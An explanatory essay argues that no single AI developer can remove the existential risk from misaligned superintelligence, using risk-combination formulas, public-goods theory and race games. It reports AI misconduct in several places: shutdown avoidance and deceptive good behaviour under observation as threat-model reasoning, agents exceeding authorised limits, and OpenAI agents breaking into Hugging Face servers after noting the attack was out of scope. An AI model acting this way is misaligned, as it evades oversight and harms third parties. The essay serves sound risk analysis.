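# Misaligned superintelligence as a shared existential risk: why one company cannot remove it and how its contribution is judged

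## The risk, the developers and the argument in outline

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he made his claims for it conditional on the machine remaining controllable.

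Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend, and it can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish it from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm and the system may work exactly as designed.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, as the Black Death did. Humanity could not learn from an existential failure and try again.

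### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

The case for the threat starts with how developers make AI models. Engineers train a modern model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting billions of internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write a goal into the model, so whatever aims it ends up with are a by-product of training. Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explained the worry on the podcast Clearer Thinking by comparing it to human appetite. Early humans ate roughly what kept them healthy, and an observer's only clue to their sweet tooth would have been that they sometimes ate honey. The gap between appetite and health became obvious only when people grew clever enough to make new foods. A model could likewise pass every test its developers set and still have an aim they never intended.

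A superintelligence could become misaligned in two ways. Thompson (2026) describes both in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, although he disputes the usual conclusion. The developer may specify the wrong goal ("outer" misalignment), or the developer may specify the right goal but the model learns a different one that scores just as well in training ("inner" misalignment). Inner misalignment is hard to detect because designers cannot yet reliably tell which subgoals a model will pursue, and a capable system would have reason to appear well behaved during training.

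The argument that a stray goal could be dangerous relies on what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Thompson's example is an AI whose job is to clean a factory. It will clean better if it can amass supplies, and it can't clean at all if somebody switches it off. So a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, even without malice towards people. The thesis describes what would be useful to a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly. It doesn't establish how single-mindedly a trained model will pursue anything, and much of the disagreement about the threat is over that question.

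People fix ordinary software after it fails, which works as long as they can see the failure and the software cannot stop them. A system that plans better than its overseers could foresee their checks, behave well under observation and act once they could no longer correct it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects this if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. In remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that people would permanently lose control of it and then "most people could die".

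The harm would fall on everyone because it would not be confined to the place where the system was built. A failed aircraft or reactor mostly harms people nearby, but an AI system can copy itself to computers in other countries. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton lists engineered viruses, cyberattacks and chaos sown "just by talking to people" among the possible means such a system could use, all of which can cross borders. A system seeking resources would also have no reason to stay within its developer's country. People who never used the product, including those in places with no AI industry, would face the same risk as its customers.

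### The argument that it would spare people

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants that the system is misaligned, acquisitive and far stronger than people, and denies that catastrophe follows. A system that gives human welfare no weight may still want what humans produce. His running example is zinc for making paperclips. Suppose the system has no rivals and people cannot flee. It can seize everything at once and gain S, after which people have little reason to go on mining, and it collects only a smaller amount s in each later period. Or it can "tax", taking T every period and leaving people enough to keep working. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, express how much the system values the next period compared with the present one. Taxing pays better than seizing when

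δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

that is, when the discounted loss of later output is at least as large as the extra gain from grabbing everything today. With invented numbers, S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition holds for any δ of at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, so he expects it to tax. He has answers for other situations too. If several superintelligences compete, people can move to whichever takes least. If a system has only one chance to take, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. The worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail together.

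The weak point is the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that the system gets more by taxing people than it could get after dispossessing them. If the invented s rises from 1 to 4, because machines now run the mines, the condition requires a δ of at least 1, which no degree of patience in the model reaches. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that even a system that is better at everything gains by leaving dull work to people and spending its own effort elsewhere. That holds only while people produce more than the land and energy they use could yield in other uses. He also suggests that people might bribe a system that needs nothing from them to stop harming them as a side effect. It is hard to see what they would offer, or who would enforce the bargain.

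Thompson's model gives some reason to doubt extinction, but much less reason to doubt existential catastrophe. His reassuring case is a "rational autocrat" that taxes humanity indefinitely, and he accepts that the same logic applies to enslavement. Permanent subjection of that kind is itself a drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### What informed people believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth round collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The same question, which has no time limit, had drawn a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% a year earlier, according to *Views on AI Existential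 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which gives the exact wording.

These are opinions, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the names.

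Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by saying that the group wrote to every author it could reach from a set of top venues, kept the topic out of the invitation and paid people to answer. Those steps help with who replies, but they don't address Dietterich's complaint about what the questions suggest to respondents. Portfolio reports that when a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be right, since a person can assign a 10% chance to a disaster and still worry more about disinformation.

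Some widely quoted figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about harm over five years, and the panel judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM also reports an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament of about a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century.

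In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than one in ten and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His claim is more severe than the one in the survey question because it counts only extinction and allows only ten years. GDN Online reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how extinction would come about. Hinton said that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so his first remark is only weak support for the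 figure.

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. That failed prediction is a reason to doubt short timelines, but less of a reason to doubt the danger itself. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, cite the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the best cases against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. Others suspect a commercial motive. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, regards the companies' pleas for government intervention as requests for protection from competition. That is a fair reason to discount what executives say, but less of a reason to discount a survey of published researchers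 or an employee who has just given up his job.

As Hindustan Times also reports, AI agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorised limits in 2026. Developers failed to keep these agents under control, even though they should be easier to oversee than the systems the developers hope to build next. None of the agents was a superintelligence, so the incidents cannot show what a superintelligence would do.

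### The developers

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest existing capability. Grey and Segerie reproduce a safety index from summer 2025 that graded seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and China's Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. None scored above a D for its preparations against existential risk. The index does not show who leads in capability, and it is more than a year old, but the main companies are still competing. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for a slower race, while Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg arguing the month before for faster American innovation.

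It is harder to judge how close the developers are to one another, because the evidence is indirect. Systems from more than one laboratory proved able to attack outside computers, which suggests that no company is alone in having such abilities. Anthropic accuses some Chinese firms of secretly collecting its models' answers to train their own, which would shorten any lead. Axios describes a dilemma in which a company that slows down risks falling behind, while one that presses ahead risks losing control. The risk of falling behind exists only if a competitor is close enough to overtake.

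### The argument

Put together, these claims make a short argument:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would harm people everywhere, whichever company built it.
2. Several developers could build one.
3. Each developer controls only its own systems.
4. So no single developer can bring the risk to humanity down to an acceptable level alone.

A version of this conclusion appears in business-school writing. *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026) warns against relying on a handful of technology companies to prevent catastrophe.

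The argument is incomplete without the claim that the rivals' systems, by themselves, already pose more risk than anyone should accept. If every other developer were safe, one careless company could make the world's risk acceptable by reforming itself. Because the developers' risks combine, a single company can make the total risk unacceptable, but it can bring the total down to an acceptable level only if the others are safe enough.

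The premise about control still allows a company to influence its rivals through its research, example and lobbying. The premise may have one exception. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and such a winner could presumably stop everyone else. This would replace the risk from rivals with another danger of the same size, and it would work only if the winner's own system stayed under control.

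If no company can deliver an acceptable outcome alone, it makes little sense to judge a company by whether it has done so. The question is then what counts as a useful contribution, and that depends on which risk one measures.

- **Total risk** is the probability of catastrophe from all developers' systems taken together. It is what matters to the people exposed to it.
- **Absolute risk** is the whole risk posed by one company's systems, with no comparison to anyone else's.
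- **Marginal risk** is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world with only the rivals' models.

Some invented numbers show how a company's absolute and marginal risk can differ. Suppose the rivals' systems carry a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, a new company's systems carry a 5% chance, and the total with both is 13%. The newcomer's absolute risk is 5%, but its marginal risk is only 3 percentage points, because in the remaining cases a rival's system would have caused a catastrophe anyway. The company could truthfully publish the smaller figure. That figure would be even smaller if the rivals became more reckless, even though the company's own systems had not changed and everyone was in greater danger.

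## How the developers' separate risks combine

Suppose that several developers each build their own systems, and write p1 for the probability that the first developer's systems cause an existential catastrophe over some fixed period, such as the next ten years. The next developer's probability is p2, and so on up to pn for the last. If the risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, then

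total = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Each bracket is the chance that one developer's systems cause no catastrophe. Humanity is safe only if every developer avoids a catastrophe, so the chances multiply. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one developer's systems cause a catastrophe.

If four developers each had an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all four would avoid one would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5%. The total risk would therefore be 18.5%. Adding the four risks would give 20%, but this double-counts cases in which more than one developer fails. If one company reduced its own risk to zero, the total would fall to 14.3%. More than three-quarters of the original risk would remain, even though that company had done everything it could with its own systems.

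When a company eliminates its own risk, the total falls by that risk multiplied by the chance that everyone else is safe. Here that is 5% × 85.7%, or 4.3 percentage points. If the rivals' combined risk were 90%, eliminating the same 5% risk would lower the total by only half a percentage point. The total also rises with the number of developers. Ten developers at 5% each would produce a total of 40%, and to keep the total to 1%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.1%.

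Real companies are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one careless developer has a risk of 15% and three careful ones have 1% each. The total is 17.5%, close to the earlier figure, but how far it can fall now depends heavily on which company improves. If a careful company goes from 1% to zero, the total falls only to 16.7%. If the careless company matches the others at 1%, the total falls to 3.9%. So a company that creates most of the danger can also remove most of it. Nobody knows the real values, and the survey of AI researchers covered AI as a whole, without dividing the risk among companies.

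The same multiplication applies across years. A hypothetical risk of 1% a year, independent from one year to the next, comes to 9.6% over ten years. Großmann (2026) similarly argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when systems operate at large scale.

### When failures are connected

The assumption that the developers' risks are independent is convenient but probably false. For example, all four developers might use the same training method, with a 5% chance that it fails on every superintelligence and a 95% chance that it works on every one. Each developer's risk would still be 5%, but the total risk would also be 5%, because either all of them would fail or none would. Removing one developer, or even three, would not reduce the total.

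Reality probably lies between these extremes. If the shared flaw has a 3% chance of existing and each developer adds an independent 2% risk, each one's risk is still about 5% and the total is 10.5%. If one developer leaves, the total falls to 8.7%, a reduction less than half as large as it would be if the risks were fully independent. The risks in the earlier example of a newcomer at 5% and rivals at 10% were also partly shared, which is why the total was 13% rather than the 14.5% that independent risks would have produced.

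Different developers' models may share flaws because their training data overlaps. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, notes that American and Chinese companies do their pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. This overlap may now matter less, since Qian also cites an estimate that pre-training's share of the computing used by OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

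Developers also train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Claims about this practice involve American as well as Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a claim that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with models including one from China's Moonshot. A model that learns from another's answers could pick up its faults, but this is an inference, since neither Qian nor Tom's Hardware discusses whether such models would fail together.

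Shared flaws make the total risk smaller than the formula gives, but interactions between systems can make it larger. Großmann argues that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that systems that behave acceptably alone can form a harmful group, through competition or feedback between them. Suppose that four independent developers each carry a 5% risk, and that interactions between their systems create a further, hypothetical 3% risk that auditing each company in isolation would not detect. The total becomes 21%, more than the sum of the four individual risks.

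In a small example from 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Those agents all came from one developer, so the case is only weak evidence of what happens between rivals' systems.

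The same incident shows that a rival's system can also reduce harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu AI's model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on some advanced American models mistook its investigation for an attack and blocked it. Nobody can yet estimate whether much more capable rival systems would increase harm more than they reduce it.

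### Weakest links and best efforts

A public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. A low risk of existential catastrophe is one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed that individual contributions to a public good can combine in different ways, and Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three of them. If x1 to xn are the contributions and X is the amount of the good that everyone ends up with, then:

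- Under a sum of efforts, X is x1 + x2 + … + xn. Donations to a common fund work like this.
- Under a weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution. If each villager builds one stretch of a flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.
- Under a best-effort rule, which Hirshleifer called "best-shot", X is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, one good vaccine is enough for everybody.

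People tend to contribute too little to public goods. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, and larger under the best-effort rule, than when efforts are summed. A villager has reason to maintain his part of the wall because his neighbours' extra work cannot keep his own house from flooding if he doesn't. But a laboratory can save money by leaving the search for a vaccine to others if it expects one of them to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players contributing in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

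Preventing every dangerous system resembles a weakest-link problem. A careful AI company cannot make up for a reckless one the way a rich donor can make up for stingy ones, because it cannot lower its own risk below zero. But under a strict weakest-link rule, an improvement by one of four equally risky developers would achieve nothing, whereas in the independent example it lowered the total risk by 4.3 points. When the risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, so a cut in one company's risk lowers the total by about as much. If failures overlap completely, so that the riskiest developer fails whenever a safer one does, the weakest-link rule becomes exact and the total equals the largest individual risk.

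Hirshleifer found that people shirk least in weakest-link problems. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. AI developers may have less reason to take care than villagers who can see a flood coming. A developer that considers the danger imaginary has no such reason, and one that expects a rival to fail anyway may decide that its own care would be wasted. The safety index that Grey and Segerie reproduce suggests how uneven developers' safety efforts were in summer 2025, with scores for existential safety ranging from 1.0 for Anthropic down to zero for Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

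Inventing an alignment method that everyone can use is closer to a best-effort problem, because one success would be enough. That success would be most valuable where developers share a flaw. In the example of the common training method, the total risk stays at 5% if one company quits, but it could fall to zero if a company finds and shares a complete repair. Every developer would still have to adopt the repair, which makes adoption a weakest-link problem again.

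Großmann doubts that there is a single prize of this kind. He cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify the behaviour of a sufficiently complex system in every situation, and he expects alignment to need constant revision as people and institutions change. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers may be able to verify systems with narrower tasks. If he is right, companies can share tools and knowledge, but each will have to keep doing much of the work on its own systems.

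### How closely rivals follow

No single company can make the total risk acceptable unless it is far ahead of the others. It would then hold almost all of the risk for the time being and could remove almost all of it. OpenAI once had roughly that kind of lead. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That median is per model, so a company that replaces its own leading model lowers the median without losing the lead.

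The largest American developers had similarly capable models in spring 2026. In a table from Epoch AI, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 159.4, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gap of about 4 points represents less than four months of progress.

It is harder to estimate how far behind the developers further back are. Most estimates cover open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025. The conversion from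 points to months is rough, since at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Other measurements give gaps of similar size. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

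These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap may also be growing, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that tighter American controls on chips and on distillation could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

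Even with a nine-month lead, a developer that did nothing beyond making its own systems perfectly safe would not remove the risk, because its followers would reach the same level nine months later and bring their own risks. A lead would matter more if AI systems began to speed up AI research by a large factor, since a few months could then become an enormous difference in ability. These measurements can't rule that out, because they all describe models well short of superintelligence.

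### A first system that protects everyone

The leading company could also use its lead to reduce the risk from other developers. If the first superintelligence were aligned, it might find and repair the weaknesses that later systems would exploit, or detect a dangerous rival early enough for people to stop it. The developers' risks would then not be independent, because one company's success would make the others' failures less harmful.

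Suppose one of the four developers, each with a 5% risk, builds superintelligence first and, if its system is aligned, that system prevents 80% of the catastrophes that the other three would cause. The total risk is the leader's own 5%, plus the 95% chance that it succeeds multiplied by one-fifth of the others' combined 14.3%. That comes to 7.7%, far below the original 18.5%. But the leader's own 5% remains, because nothing protects people from the first system. If hurrying to be first raises the leader's risk from 5% to 15%, the total rises to 17.4% and almost all of the benefit is lost. These numbers are invented, and the 80% is the most speculative.

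Cybersecurity offers a modest analogy. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partner organisations had been using it to fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

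This protection is incomplete, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Repairing software is also much easier to accept than restraining other people's AI, and such restraint would bring back the danger of a winner able to take over the world.

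### Computing power and stolen weights

The number of developers in the formula might stay small because few can afford the computing power. Fewer companies would then have to succeed or agree, but none could ensure an acceptable total risk by itself unless it were the only one left. If each developer's risk were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be 14.3% with three developers and 9.8% with two.

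Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the constraint on Chinese developers, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases for lack of chips. But Epoch AI's table suggests that followers can manage with much less computing power. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and it scored 148.2. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150.0 with roughly eleven times as many. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as many as Kimi and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but errors would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

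Running a finished model costs far less than training one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So a high training cost limits who can create a dangerous model much more than it limits who can use one once the weights are available.

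Part of the followers' saving may come from the leaders' own models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three American agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of using large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the accusation is right, a leader's work makes its rivals more capable even when its weights stay secret, and a leader that slowed down would also slow its rivals somewhat.

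Theft of the weights would spread the risk more directly. The thief would get much of the model's ability without paying to train it, and could run it without the original company's safeguards. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, summarising a Financial Times investigation, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

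A thief who steals a model's weights counts as another developer in the formula. If the stolen copy had an independent risk of 5%, an invented figure, the total would rise from 18.5% for the original four developers to 22.6%. But the copy would also carry any misalignment that training had left in the weights, so its failures would probably be correlated with those of the original. A company that discovered the fault could shut down its own copy but not the thief's. AISI notes that weights a developer publishes deliberately cannot be withdrawn either. According to Newsit, Anthropic accepts that it must invest more to resist state attackers, while OpenAI points to its several layers of protection.

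## Why a company that slows down alone may be overtaken

The formula for total risk treats each developer's risk as a fixed number, but companies respond to one another. If one slows down to work on safety, its rivals might slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to win its customers. Game theory is the study of choices like these, where each player's best decision depends on what the others decide.

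### Two games

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that makes both businesses worthless. The table shows the expected payoffs when that chance is 10%, with the company's own payoff first and its rival's second. All the numbers are invented.

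| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| Company races | 72, 18 | 45, 45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, the company gets 72 by racing and 50 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 45 by racing and 18 by holding back. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 45, although both would get 50 if they held back. A company that holds back alone loses most of its market, and the danger is just as great because its rival is still racing.

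If the chance of catastrophe is 50% instead, the payoffs change:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| Company races | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. The company now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (50 against 40) and by racing if its rival races (25 against 10). Both companies holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 37.5%.

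In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would break its promise to hold back even if it were certain that its rival would keep the same promise, so only enforcement can help. In a stag hunt, a company would hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would too. In the example with a 50% chance of catastrophe, holding back is the better bet if the company thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. If the chance of catastrophe were 90%, a likelihood of about 7% would be enough.

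People disagree about which game describes the AI race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which the temptation to race stays the same as players join but each one's restraint achieves less. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the popular argument that "they" will build it if "we" don't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that the dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two tables show the same kind of switch.

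Two company leaders have expressed support for a joint pause, which is consistent with a stag hunt but does not establish one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with their exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The two games differ in what a company would do if its rivals had paused and it could race ahead alone, and neither leader was asked what he would do in that case.

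### Cutting corners to win

A race can also make each company's own systems more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

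The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping. Another number, e, measures enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

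se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

Each team's safety level equals the importance of skill (μ) divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity between them (e). If the result is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, the chance is 75%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the importance of skill brings it back to 50%.

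Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, because both teams choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to make up for it. If both know each other's capability as well, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra competitors can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, since the weak teams that take chances are unlikely to win.

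Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate what happens if one team commits itself to full safety, but the result can be worked out from their assumptions. Take the two teams with μ and e at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability. If the other team kept its safety at 0.5, it would win seven times out of eight, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%. But its best reply is to raise its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take as much risk to win. It then wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The cautious team loses more often than before, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins no longer carry a risk of disaster.

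So being overtaken is not always a reason to race. But this result holds only if the rival believes the commitment and prefers a safe victory to a quick one. It also depends on the race ending when somebody wins, whereas real companies would go on building systems.

### When one of three laboratories slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a smaller benefit from one company's restraint. In its model, three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that laboratories at full speed use half their computing power this way, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,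 a forecasting group, not from measurements.

A common rule that maximised the three laboratories' joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory adopted that slow pace, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One laboratory's restraint would therefore achieve about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

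The rivals keep going because delay costs one laboratory much more than it costs all three together. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs only the interest on postponed profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger, and it also becomes less likely to lead the market. It accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all the laboratories together would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

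Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month, 33 times the requirement under the common rule. Almost all of it comes from the contest for the prize.

A laboratory that slows down still gains computing power, which limits the delay. In Gan's calibration, halving its research share delays its arrival by only about four months. But winning the prize depends on timing relative to rivals. A laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

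Rivals may speed up when one laboratory shows a little restraint. Gan calculates that, with N laboratories, they slow down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each surviving laboratory keeps whoever wins, which is three times with three laboratories and eight times with four. The benefits of coordination also depend on the assumed danger. A common rule would reduce the risk by 69 percentage points in the main case, but by 21 if the risk at full speed were 25%.

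### When two firms would pace themselves

In Gan's model each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it, so no laboratory can punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that slows down. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because they know that if they cheat, the others will stop cooperating with them. This works if they are patient, expect the relationship to continue and can see what the others do. Dasdan doubts that AI development meets these conditions.

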